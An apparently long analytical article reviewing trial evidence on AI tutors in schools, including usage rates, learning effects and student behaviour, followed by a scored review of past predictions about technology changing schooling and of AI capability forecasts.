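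The gains in Sierra Leone and Nigeria may not carry over to richer school systems. Oreopoulos and Low note that older math software had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. Having somebody organize students' use of these tools still seems to matter a lot. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal tested whether more structured support would improve results at 83 government boarding schools in India that all had Khan Academy. They attribute the usual disappointing results of such software to technical hurdles, crowded timetables and schools' doubts that it works.

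### The 5 percent problem

Most schools leave the use of software largely to students. In Education Next in 2024, Laurence Holt called the usual result the "5 percent problem" because the impressive effects that studies report for math software often come from the small minority who use it as recommended. In one typical case, 181,000 students had access to a math platform, and 5% of them used it for at least 30 minutes a week. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, writes that the other 95% either don't log in at home or sit idly through scheduled class time.

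The reported effect could be misleading even for the 5% of students who use the software properly, because students who stick to a schedule of math practice are often motivated and would have improved anyway.

Usage figures for Goblins, an AI math tutor that can talk aloud and draw on a shared whiteboard, depend heavily on how use is defined. An Arizona district offered it to 6,000 middle schoolers in 2025–26. Barshay reports that half of them solved at least two problems a week, and that these students scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end math test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The comparison can't show that Goblins caused the higher scores. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, the more common recommendation, so by that standard Goblins did not solve the 5 percent problem.

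The two-year Tennessee trial removed most of the usual obstacles to using an AI tutor. Hamilton County students who were behind in math already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each of 18 middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend that session practicing on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and software without AI.

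Students in the chosen grades averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week, although the timetable allowed more than two hours. Assemblies, testing and absences took up much of the remaining time. The average also includes students who had caught up and left the sessions. Compared with the other grades, their scores rose by about 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.08 SD in the second. The estimated effect of attending the sessions for the whole second year was 0.14 SD.

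In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan wants readers to use this last figure as their reference point, and points out that it is in the range of results from earlier experiments with learning software. It is also close to the 0.16 SD effect of large human tutoring programs, which cost several thousand dollars per student per year instead of about $15. But the figure measures the effect of the whole program, and the AI tutor may have contributed very little.

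Oreopoulos and Low estimate that each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI found a gain of 0.005 SD an hour on average, and 0.009 SD in classrooms where students mastered the most skills per hour of practice. Students who mastered more skills improved more, but once the researchers accounted for skills mastered, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better. At 0.007 SD an hour, a gain of 0.16 SD would take around 22 hours of practice a year, about twice as many hours as students practiced in the second year.

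Almost every student (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced. Khan told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open by itself on exercise pages, and Oreopoulos and Low could detect no change in how often students wrote to it, which suggests that the low use wasn't simply due to the chat icon being easy to ignore. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to take a more active part in practice, but too late for the trial.

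Human encouragement raises use of AI tutors, though not always by enough to improve learning. In the elementary schools where nearly half of the students working alone never used an AI reading platform, other students had a human tutor to keep them engaged. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the human tutors added one to four minutes of use a week. Reading scores didn't improve, which isn't surprising given so little extra use.

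### Lower grades with little use

When the University of Maryland tested an AI assistant in its courses, few students used it, yet grades were lower in the courses that had it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructors chose. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the provost asked Jing Liu, a professor of education policy there, to test it. In fall 2025, Liu's team randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses.

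*AI la facultate*, a report on the Romanian news site Playtech, says that among 1,353 students in different sections of the same courses, those with access to an AI assistant finished 4.12 points lower on a 100-point scale, a loss of 0.37 standard deviations. Across all 2,379 students, the gap was 2.88 points and not statistically significant. Only 14.63% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about two in five of those used it for only one session.

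So few users are unlikely to have lowered the average this much on their own. To account for the whole 4.12 points, they would have had to lose an average of 28 points each (4.12 ÷ 0.146), enough to turn a solid B into an F. Either the assistant also affected students who never opened it, or part of the gap has another cause.

Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports that students with access to the AI assistant were much less active on the course website and may have gone to office hours less, which could have lowered their grades. But with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could also have produced some of the difference in grades. The trial is a good reason not to assume that adding an AI assistant is harmless, but weak evidence that using one lowers grades by about 0.37 SD.

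### What students type

Students who do open a tutor often give it very little to work with. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages that students sent Khanmigo during math exercises in the second year of their trial:

| Kind of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A math question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
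| "idk", requests for the answer and similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages | 9.3% |

Only about one in seven messages that students in Tennessee sent to an AI tutor contained a question or some reasoning. Some were bare answers, which aren't necessarily a bad sign, because a tutor that asks short questions will get short replies. One student asked for an essay on the history of pizza. Tutoring benchmarks mostly measure how well a model responds to students who have shown their work or explained what they don't understand, which these students seldom did.

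The Maryland students also mostly asked for direct answers, explanations or solutions, which made up 73.8% of their 3,460 requests. Another 0.7% were for feedback on work they had already done.

The Tennessee practice experiment is the best test of what AI adds to ordinary software, because both groups used the same program and only one had an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and got through fewer questions. Some students, also chosen at random, had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among them, the AI tutor improved results a week later on one item they had practiced, but not on the test as a whole. Chatting with an AI tutor takes time away from practice, so the tutor has to help students enough to make up for the problems they no longer reach.

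### After the AI is gone

Students can do very well while using an AI tutor and still learn nothing from it. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students in fall 2023. After teachers reviewed a math topic, students practiced with ChatGPT, with a version of it that gave hints but not answers, or without AI. The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to these three groups. All students then took a test without AI.

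Students with ChatGPT solved 48% more of the practice problems than students with no AI, then scored 17% lower on the test. Students with the tutor that gave hints solved 127% more and scored about the same on the test as students with no AI, but they believed they had done significantly better. Practice scores and student surveys would therefore have overstated how much this tutor helped students learn.

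Current models may cause less harm than ChatGPT did in this study, because they would make far fewer mistakes. ChatGPT answered only half of the problems correctly, and its method was wrong 42% of the time. But the researchers attributed most of the harm to students simply asking for the answer, and a better model would give those students more correct answers to copy.

More recent experiments suggest that using AI can hurt people's later performance without it, even when the problems are easy for the AI. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) reports on three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In one, 354 people solved 12 fraction problems with or without a chatbot, and then three more without it. Those who had used the chatbot failed or skipped more of the final three. Each experiment took about 15 minutes, so some of the difference may come from annoyance at losing a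 convenient tool rather than lost skill. In a smaller but longer study in the Stanford review, 85 Brazilian undergraduates took a surprise test 45 days after preparing a presentation, and those who had used ChatGPT did worse. They had also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8 for the others.

Gains from learning with AI can last. In another study that Walker and colleagues reviewed, 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic, and those who used AI still knew more a week later than those who didn't. The gains lasted better among students who mainly asked for explanations than among those who mainly had AI draft their essays, though students chose how to use it. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave an AI tutor to some of 334 university students in Germany who were studying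 for a test with prize money. Students with the tutor did better than those with only the textbook. Students who could use the tutor from the start also did better than those who had to read alone for ten minutes first, so making students struggle before they get help isn't always better.

Students' opinions of AI are a poor guide to how much they learn from it. In an experiment with 344 English students aged 14 and 15, most preferred a chatbot to taking notes, even though the students who only used the chatbot learned least. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* compares two sections of an economics course. Students in the section that used AI were more engaged and confident but got the same exam scores. The classes were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference in learning.

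### Choosing the next problem

An AI tutor can also help in ways that don't require students to ask good questions. In Taiwan, 770 high school students took a five-month online course in Python programming, all with the same AI tutor, which didn't give away answers. Half got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the rest, a separate algorithm chose each problem based on the student's answers, how many times they had revised their code and the quality of their conversations with the tutor.

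Students given the personalized order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on a final exam taken without AI. Every student had the chatbot, so the difference came from the order. According to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*, the students with the personalized order also practiced for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others. The researchers think the right level of difficulty kept them working. If they are right, personalizing the order is a way to get students to put in the effort that learning requires.

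Decades before chatbots, tutoring programs were already estimating what a student knew and picking the next problem to match. The students in the after-school programming course were volunteers, and many were highly motivated and wanted to strengthen their college applications. Beginners and students from less elite schools gained the most, which is encouraging, but a beginner who signs up for such a course is very different from a student who has to attend remedial math.

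The system's inventor described the gain as six to nine months of schooling but admitted that the conversion was imperfect. The effect was smaller than the one in Sierra Leone, which Google described as more than a year of schooling.

### Chatbots that students find for themselves

Students have adopted chatbots on their own, much faster than schools have adopted any tutoring product. An optimist could argue that slow adoption in schools therefore hardly matters. Economy for Everyone, a policy website, cites a College Board survey in which the share of American high school students who used AI rose from 79% to 84% between January and May 2025. It also cites a survey in which 66% of American teenagers used AI for schoolwork.

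If using ChatGPT for schoolwork greatly helped or harmed students' learning, the effect should appear in test scores. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability* estimates this use from how much ChatGPT use fell in different areas of the United States when schools closed for the summer in 2023 and 2024. A bigger fall suggests that students in an area had been using it more for schoolwork. The study finds no meaningful difference, in either direction, between high school test results in those areas and results elsewhere. This held across subjects and for both high- and low-scoring students.

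The method uses younger children's scores as a sensible check. Children in grades 3 to 5 were mostly too young to use ChatGPT for schoolwork, but their scores would still show it if areas with heavy use had merely recovered faster or more slowly from the pandemic. However, gains for some students can cancel out losses for others in regional averages, and the data on use mostly predate the latest models.

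Data on individual problems are more worrying. FutureEd, a think tank, describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a study of students' work on the math platform ALEKS before and after ChatGPT's release. Text problems were easier to paste into a chatbot than problems with graphs. Older students began to spend less time on the text problems, but only when unsupervised, and the change grew over almost three years. Walker and colleagues report that on later supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25% for text problems relative to graph problems. At that rate, a student who used to get 70% right would get about 64%.

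The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A loss on one kind of practice problem could be too small to affect a whole region's exam results, especially if AI helped the same students elsewhere. The ALEKS data also cover more of 2025, when more students were using AI. Neither study shows the large gains one would expect if millions of students had in effect gained a good private tutor.

Higher grades aren't good evidence of learning gains either. At a large Israeli university, grades rose by about one point out of 100 in courses where AI was most useful, and by 2.5 points for weaker students. Those students did no better in later courses where AI was less help, which suggests that they handed in better work without learning more. AI use can spread without schools' involvement, but a forecast of better learning needs separate evidence about how students use it.

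### Teachers and government plans

AI could still improve learning indirectly by helping teachers. In a trial in England with 259 science teachers at 68 schools, those who got ChatGPT and a guide to using it saved 25 minutes a week on lesson preparation, or 31%. The quality of their plans did not detectably drop, but these results do not establish whether their students learned more.

The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial in Turkey that measured students' results. It involved 193 teachers at a chain of private schools, some of whom got an AI assistant that the researchers had customized to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks in spring 2025, these teachers used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams, and mostly accepted the material with little revision. Their students found lessons less interesting and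 enjoyable. Exam scores didn't change on average, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers.

The other teachers could use any AI they liked, so the study tested the effect of adding one more AI tool. The harm to weaker teachers' students contrasts with the results of Tutor CoPilot, which helped the lowest-rated tutors most. Tutor CoPilot suggested replies to a particular student's mistake, whereas the Turkish teachers used their assistant to produce material for whole lessons.

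England's government plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils. The two-year Tennessee trial is probably the closest evidence for this plan, since its students were also behind and the tutor was part of the school day. If a quarter of English pupils got such a tutor and gained 0.08 SD in a year, the national average would rise by 0.02 SD, which would be nearly impossible to see in exam results. Using the tutors in regular lessons, as teachers did in Sierra Leone, might produce much larger gains. A forecast for the English plan needs to specify how many minutes a week pupils will spend with the tutor and who will be in the room.

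## Past predictions that technology would soon change schooling

For more than a century, people have confidently predicted that new technology would transform schools, and enough time has passed to check their predictions. Most are effect forecasts, and many had no clear date. Predictions scored here that said "soon" or "in a few years", or gave no date, are allowed ten years, which is generous to the forecasters. A prediction that came true only in part counts as a partial hit, and a forecaster who repeats a prediction gets one score for it.

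### Film, computers and online courses

In July 1913 Thomas Edison told an interviewer that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would change completely within ten years. His words appear in a newspaper article from the time, *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*. People usually quote a 1922 version, in which Edison gave film "a few years" to replace textbooks. Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces both to the magazines that published them.

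Edison had a list of about 4,000 subjects to film and planned to rent the films to schools for eight dollars a week, which he pointed out was too little to hire a good teacher. By 1925 he accepted that film had mostly become entertainment. He said educators had failed to respond, and predicted that textbooks would remain the main way of teaching for only another ten years. Time magazine reported a version of this prediction with a 20-year deadline. Textbooks were still in use after all of these dates.

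His predictions about the technology itself were more accurate. In the 1913 interview he said that color film was coming and that talking pictures would offer good operettas within five years. Both arrived, although talking pictures didn't catch on until the late 1920s. In 1911 he had also made a more modest prediction about schools, that film would "largely supplement" print and help to teach many elementary subjects, which is roughly how schools use video today.

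The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who set up a computer teaching laboratory at Stanford with IBM's help in 1963, predicted in *The Uses of Computers in Education* that "in a few more years" millions of schoolchildren would have a personal tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle. Pacific Standard's *The Intellectual Father of Personalized Education* dates the article to 1966. In 1965, American campuses had a little over 800 computers in total.

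Ten years later, nothing of the kind existed. Markoff (2014), in *Patrick Suppes, Pioneer in Computerized Learning, Dies at 92*, called Suppes prescient, and his description fits chatbots fairly well, at least in that they are well-informed. But "a few more years" turned out to be more than fifty, so a school that planned around the prediction in 1966 would have wasted its money.

Suppes also expressed doubts in *Computer-Assisted Instruction*, where he pointed out that more than 800 years separated serious block printing in China from the widespread use of books in Western schools. On his more pessimistic days, he wondered whether it would be well into the twenty-first century before schools could afford to use computers widely. This was too pessimistic about computers in general, but much closer to the truth about personal tutors than his confident prediction was.

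Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI pioneer at MIT, said in 1984 that "the computer will blow up the school", but only where children had enough access to computers (The Daily Papert, 2011). By school he meant classes, exams, age groups and a set curriculum. Education Week (1983) reported that he did not expect to achieve his vision in the near future. He imagined perhaps one lecture a week in each subject, with students otherwise directing their own work toward set goals.

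It is fair to judge Papert's prediction only from when children had the computers. Maine began giving every seventh grader a laptop in 2002, and its schools still have classes, exams and age groups. The prediction therefore counts as wrong, although his admirers could dispute this because "enough access" is vague. Education Week (1993) reported Papert's own explanation, that schools had made the computer support the status quo. In a later passage quoted by Elon University, he still expected school to change radically or collapse.

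On a videodisc from about 1986, transcribed by The Daily Papert, Papert made a more modest prediction. He said that computers would be an important part of the school of the future, and that children there wouldn't sit at desks writing with pencil and paper all day. He was partly right, since the computers came, but so far the desks and pencils have stayed.

In their 2008 book *Disrupting Class*, the Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen and his coauthors Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson predicted that half of American high school courses would be online by 2019. They got the date by fitting an S-shaped curve to early enrollment figures, much as forecasters now do with AI benchmark scores. In 2019 the great majority of courses were still taught in classrooms. The prediction would be correct if every course that used some online software counted as online, but it would then describe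 little change. In 2020 the pandemic forced almost all courses online, and schools went back to classrooms when they could.

Sebastian Thrun, a co-founder of the online-course company Udacity, told *Wired* in 2012 that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education. This looks very unlikely today, but it can't be scored until 2062, so it hasn't yet been shown wrong as Christensen and Horn's prediction was.

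### What Gates said in April 2023

GeekWire and NDTV gave different accounts of when Bill Gates expected AI to be a good tutor. They differ because, as the full transcript shows, Gates made several predictions in the same conversation and gave dates for only some of them.

Gates applied the 18 months to a helper for teachers, saying that over that period "the AIs will come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing." This prediction came true by its deadline of October 2024. An article syndicated on the site of WVYB, a radio station, lists feedback on the first draft of an essay among the ordinary uses of AI tools. The prediction was an easy one, since Gates said in the same talk that the models were already good at commenting on essays. He did not predict how much students' writing would improve.

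Gates also expected AI to do for math within 18 months what it could already do for reading and writing. At the time, ChatGPT couldn't multiply, which he and his interviewer joked about. The models improved shortly before the deadline. Meyer (2024), in *Bill Gates Tells Oprah About Edtech's Past, Not Its Future*, cites OpenAI's results on a competition math exam, where GPT-4o scored 13.4%. The o1-preview model, released in September 2024, scored 56.7%, and the full o1 model, which OpenAI announced that month but released later, scored 83.3%. But Gates had also said that AI would "amp up what we're able to do in math", and by the deadline there was no good evidence of that in schools, so his prediction was only partly borne out.

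The famous part of Gates's prediction, that AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could", had no date and remains open. He said only that "we're not that far" and that the personal tutor didn't exist yet. His standard was also extremely high. An AI that matched novice tutors, or even most experts, would not meet it.

Another of Gates's predictions got much less attention. In a rather tangled sentence, he suggested that AI had a strong chance of being the first technology to bring a meaningful benefit to education within its first five years. That period ends in November 2027 if counted from ChatGPT's release, or April 2028 if counted from the talk. This is the talk's only dated claim about education as a whole, and it will be hard to score because Gates didn't say what he meant by a meaningful benefit.

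He was fairly cautious in other ways, and his warnings have held up well. He said that people constantly overestimate technology's effect on education, that AI wouldn't immediately help with motivation, and that only a very small percentage of students take advantage of unlimited practice.

### How the headlines changed it

News reports applied the deadline to other claims. CNBC wrote that chatbots were on track to help children learn to read and improve their writing in 18 months. Gates had mentioned reading, but he described a "reading research assistant", which is useful to somebody who can already read. Futurism added "during the next few years" to his remark about tutors, which he had not dated.

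The education historian Diane Ravitch, who quoted the CNBC story on her blog, summarized the prediction as AI teaching reading and writing better and more cheaply than a human in 18 months. International Business Times' *Bill Gates says AI chatbots like ChatGPT can replace human teachers* (2023) presented it as a prediction about jobs. Asia Business Daily's *Bill Gates* reported the prediction more carefully, applying the 18 months to AI as an assistant teacher.

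The merged prediction, that AI would teach children to read better than a human by October 2024, would have been clearly wrong. Stanford SCALE's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes a girl who used Amira, an AI reading tutor, in 2025. When she stumbled over the word "usually", Amira spent time defining it, but her mother said the girl knew what it meant and just hadn't decoded it.

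Gates was right about the writing assistant and half right about math, and it is too early to call his prediction about the tutor wrong. Many of his readers nonetheless remember a failed prediction, and a track record built from headlines would be inaccurate.

In February 2025, Gates said on *The Tonight Show* that "over the next decade" great medical advice and great tutoring would become free and commonplace, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Bill Gates*. Huddleston's *Bill Gates*, written for CNBC, quoted the same words under a headline that AI would replace doctors and teachers within ten years. The headline had some basis, since Gates also said that humans wouldn't be needed "for most things", but tutoring can become free without any school losing its teachers. The prediction comes due in 2035. Free AI tutoring of some kind already exists, so most of the disagreement will be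 about whether it is "great".

### Khan's revolution and Duolingo's

Sal Khan said in his 2023 TED talk that education was "at the cusp" of probably its biggest positive transformation ever, which would come from giving every student on the planet an AI tutor. His 2024 book predicted an affordable tutor for every student, and Bailey endorsed that vision in *AI Tutors*.

The part about affordability has largely come true. *The summer of the AI tutor* (AI Central, 2026) gives Khanmigo's price as $4 a month, and several general chatbots are free. Access also grew quickly. Sheahan's *The Open Thing* summarizes an article in *The Atlantic* that says that the number of students with access to Khanmigo rose from 40,000 to almost a million, but that usage didn't change.

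The transformation Sal Khan predicted hasn't happened. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said in Chalkbeat's *Sal Khan once said AI would revolutionize schools* that she was not seeing a revolution so far. The same article revisits Hobart High School in Indiana, an early adopter featured on *60 Minutes*. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher there, no longer uses Khanmigo in class, although the district's superintendent still finds it useful. Khan now describes AI as part of the solution and thinks investing in "the human systems" would help most.

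In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan objects to the conclusion that AI tutoring has failed. He writes that the first version of Khanmigo changed learning less than many had hoped, but that its redesigned successor is far more effective. He also says that some of what he envisioned will take longer. In May 2024 he and his son made a video of an AI tutor that could see what they were drawing and talk about it. Two years later, Khan Academy was only starting to see models that could do this outside a demonstration.

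If "at the cusp" means within ten years, Khan's prediction could still come true until 2033. Evidence from the first three years counts against it. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains in the Tennessee trial looked similar to those from ordinary Khan Academy practice.

Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of the language app Duolingo, chose a much later date. Ivanova (2025), in *Duolingo CEO says AI is a better teacher than humans*, reports that he expects computers to do most teaching within the next few decades, which means by about 2045 or later. He expects schools to survive, partly because parents need childcare. His argument is mostly about scale, because a teacher with 30 students can't give each one individual attention and a computer can. He also said that history might be better taught with well-produced videos, which AI couldn't yet make well. His prediction that learning would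 not be completely different the following year was correct but very safe.

### Predictions that did well

In the summer of 1983, Harold Howe II, a former US Commissioner of Education, wrote about computers in schools in the College Board's magazine. The College Board says he explained why computers were not a passing fad, and he was right. He also wrote that students would need to understand the problems computers brought as well as how to operate them. Schools are now having much the same discussion about AI.

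In a November 2023 essay, Sean Geraghty and Mike Goldstein, who led research at the math tutoring company Cuemath, predicted that AI tutors would help motivated students a great deal and others very little. Geraghty later summarized these two effects in Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive* as "transformative" and "mere meh". The prediction about less motivated students has held up very well. The one about motivated students is harder to judge, because students who benefit from AI are often students who would have done well anyway, and "transformative" was probably too strong. The essay still counts as correct overall, because it was mainly about the split between students, and researchers have since found one. Oreopoulos said in Chalkbeat's *AI can help students learn new material, but many aren't using it* that the technology was ready for a keen student who wanted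 a tutor, but that most students didn't use it that way.

Jacobs (2023), in *AI tutors will help motivated students, but*, reports that Geraghty and Goldstein also imagined repeating a 2018 Khan Academy study in 2025 with Khanmigo. In the original study, 11% of students used the site for the recommended 30 minutes a week. Geraghty and Goldstein guessed that 20% would use the AI tutor. Nobody seems to have run the repeat study. AI Central reports that 15% of students with access to Khanmigo use it regularly, but that figure isn't directly comparable. The 11% baseline is also uncertain, because a later study cited in The Hedgehog Review (2025) found that only 18,009 of 329,957 students, about 5%, reached 30 minutes a week.

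In 2024 Geraghty tried GPT-4o with Nash, a 16-year-old intern who was teaching himself statistics. The model impressed Geraghty more than he had expected. He estimated that AI was worse than a typical human tutor for 80% of students, about the same for 15% and better for 5%. This is one person's guess, and Nash was in the 5%. It is still more useful than most published claims about AI tutors, because Geraghty specified which students and tutors he meant.

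Others saw the problem even earlier. Meyer argued in *It's Pretty Clear That These Math Students Aren't Interested* (June 2023) that the students best placed to use chatbot tutors at home were the ones who needed them least. The count excludes this claim because it was more a description of students at the time than a forecast. It was right about tutoring products but would have been badly wrong about chatbots in general, which students adopted in enormous numbers. Larry Ferlazzo (2024), a teacher, wrote that AI would be useless if students didn't feel like engaging with it. The count excludes this claim too, because it could hardly have turned out to be false.

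### Technologies that spread

Some technologies did change schools. Education Week (2024) cites the book and the chalkboard, which it says transformed learning by making it cheaper and more reliable. The chalkboard gave teachers a new way to illustrate an idea to the whole class at once.

Laptops are a recent example. Khan told Gates on Gates Notes' *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* that it was now unusual to find a school without a laptop for every student in, say, a math class. Software spread even faster during the pandemic. Jessie Woolley-Wilson, who ran the math software company DreamBox and interviewed Gates at the 2023 conference, said the average district went from about 600 education technologies to more than 1,400. She added that many districts were now asking what they had got for the money.

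Chatbots have probably spread faster than any of these. AI Central reports that 92% of students use AI tools when studying. A 2022 forecast that most students would use AI within five years would have been right, though it would have sounded reckless at the time.

These technologies didn't require schools to reorganize much. Teachers could use the chalkboard in the lessons they were already giving. In Khan's example of laptops at work, most of the class practices for 20 minutes while the teacher helps ten students. This change is useful, but it is the kind Papert complained about, because it keeps the class, the curriculum and the teacher. Students adopted chatbots without waiting for schools. The predictions that failed depended on schools giving something up or paying for machines that didn't yet exist.

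### The count

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edison, 1913: film replaces school books | 1923 | Miss |
| Suppes, 1966: millions of children have a computer tutor like Aristotle | 1976 | Miss |
| Howe, 1983: school computers are not a passing fad | 1993 | Hit |
| Papert, 1984: computers end classes, exams and age groups | 2012, ten years after Maine's laptops | Miss |
| Papert, about 1986: computers matter in school, and pencil-and-paper days end | About 1996 | Partial hit |
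| Christensen and Horn, 2008: half of high school courses are online | 2019 | Miss |
| Gates, 2023: AI gives feedback on writing as a teacher's aide | October 2024 | Hit |
| Gates, 2023: AI does for math what it does for writing | October 2024 | Partial hit |
| Geraghty and Goldstein, 2023: AI tutors help motivated students and few others | 2025 | Hit |
| Gates, 2023: AI brings a meaningful benefit to education in its first five years | 2027 or 2028 | Not due |
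| Gates, 2023: AI is as good a tutor as any human could be | No date given | Open |
| Khan, 2023: AI tutors bring education's biggest transformation | 2033 | Not due |
| Gates, 2025: great tutoring is free and commonplace | 2035 | Not due |
| Von Ahn, 2025: computers do most teaching | About 2045 or later | Not due |
| Thrun, 2012: ten institutions provide all higher education | 2062 | Not due |

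Of the nine predictions that have come due, three were hits, two were partial hits and four were misses. The four misses were the only predictions of a large change across schools. The other five were about what a tool would be used for, whether it would last or who would benefit from it.

Four predictions are a very small sample. If such predictions came true 30% of the time, four in a row would still fail about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The record is good evidence against a success rate of 80% or 90%, which is roughly how confident these forecasters sounded, but it can't distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 30%.

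The sample is also biased, because people collect famous failures. Edison's line about textbooks is well known largely because the historian Larry Cuban opened a chapter of his 1986 book on classroom technology with it, and we know Papert's remark about blowing up the school through the same book. Two of the four misses therefore owe much of their fame to one historian interested in disappointed hopes. Hindsight affects the hits too, since the 2023 essay gets attention now for having been right. Howe was presumably arguing with people who thought school computers were a fad, and hardly anyone remembers them.

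The cases are also not independent. Counting each of Edison's deadlines separately would change zero out of four to zero out of seven without adding much information. Khan's and Gates's recent predictions are even more closely linked. OpenAI's leaders approached Khan in the summer of 2022 to show him what their technology could do in education, and OpenAI demonstrated its new model to Gates at a dinner a few months later. Gates then mentioned Khanmigo in his 2023 talk. Their predictions will probably succeed or fail together, so they should count as little more than one.

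Many of the forecasters had made similar promises before. Meyer found Gates describing personalized learning software in nearly the same terms in 2012, 2013, 2016 and 2017. In NEPC's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, recalls that Khan had also predicted a personalized learning revolution. Most of the forecasters also had something to sell. Edison was promoting a home film projector, and Thrun, Khan and von Ahn ran organizations that offered the kind of teaching they were predicting.

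The best reason to expect a different result this time is that earlier machines couldn't hold a conversation. Films couldn't answer questions, and the computers of 1966 could do little more than check answers and choose the next exercise. After Watson won a television quiz show, IBM spent five years and $100 million trying to make it a tutor. The team gave up in 2017 because, one of its leaders said, "the technology wasn't there". Language models have removed much of that obstacle, so the failure of Suppes's prediction is weaker evidence about the next ten years than it would have been in 2020.

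It matters less for the other three failed predictions. Edison's films could show a class what he said they could, children eventually got the computers Papert predicted, and online courses worked well enough for the students who finished them. Gates also underestimated the technology. In 2022 he expected an AI to take two or three years to get a top score on a high school biology exam, and OpenAI did it in a few months. A forecaster can therefore greatly underestimate what AI will be able to do and still expect too much from schools' use of it.

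## How accurate forecasts of AI capability have been

Gates's forecast for the biology exam was too slow, but it was one person's guess. Since 2016, researchers have collected thousands of predictions from large groups about what AI will be able to do and when, and enough of them can now be checked to judge how accurate they were. Most of the large errors also came from predicting slower progress than occurred.

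### Researchers' forecasts from 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, asked AI researchers when computers would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, beating the best StarCraft players or writing a best-selling novel. The 352 who replied had all published at one of two leading conferences. For each task, they estimated the number of years until the chance of success reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

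Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the survey's median answers six and a half years later. The researchers surveyed had expected AI to manage about 9 of the 32 tasks by then, and Levermore judged that it had managed 10. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. If all their predicted waiting times had been 1.5 times longer or shorter, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling their dates at random among the tasks gave 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks AI would manage first.

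This score is decent but not brilliant. A forecaster who knew only that AI would manage about a third of the tasks, and gave each one a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215.

The task closest to education was writing a high school history essay that would earn high grades. The researchers thought AI was as likely as not to be able to do this by 2023. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, dates the achievement to 2023 and calls the forecast exactly right. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Alexander also writes that AI started producing such essays "last year". The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to, and OpenAI could presumably have met that standard in 2021. The forecast was therefore exactly right, one year too late or two years too late, depending on which date is used.

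That choice has a surprisingly large effect on the researchers' score. Levermore compared the forecasts with what was feasible five and a half years after the survey, and rounded each one down to the nearest probability the researchers had given. A task with a 50% date of 2023 counted as a 10% forecast. It adds 0.81 to the total squared error if the judge accepts that AI could do the task by then, and 0.01 if not. Averaged over 32 tasks, judging this one task differently moves the Brier score by 0.025, the whole gap between the researchers and the person who said 31% every time.

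Judges disagreed on the number of successes. Levermore counted 10, while Alexander's two tables mark 11 and 9. The tables differ on whether AI could already transcribe accented speech as well as a human and whether it could already build a 3D model of a scene from a video. Levermore's 90% range for the number of successes was 7 to 15.

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, and the new group's forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had managed nine of the tasks by 2023, all earlier than the group expected. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT managed five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, although it had done so in 2019.

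The comparison with 2016 is slightly unfair because every date the 2022 group gave was 2024 or later, so a success in 2023 could only count as early. But if the group had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 tasks should have been achieved before their 10% dates, and eight were.

Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Respondents in both surveys expected moderately hard tasks to be five to ten years away. The second survey came six years after the first, and its typical predicted date was three years later. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group's good score was partly luck, because five to ten years happened to be roughly correct at the time.

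### Benchmarks and the math olympiad

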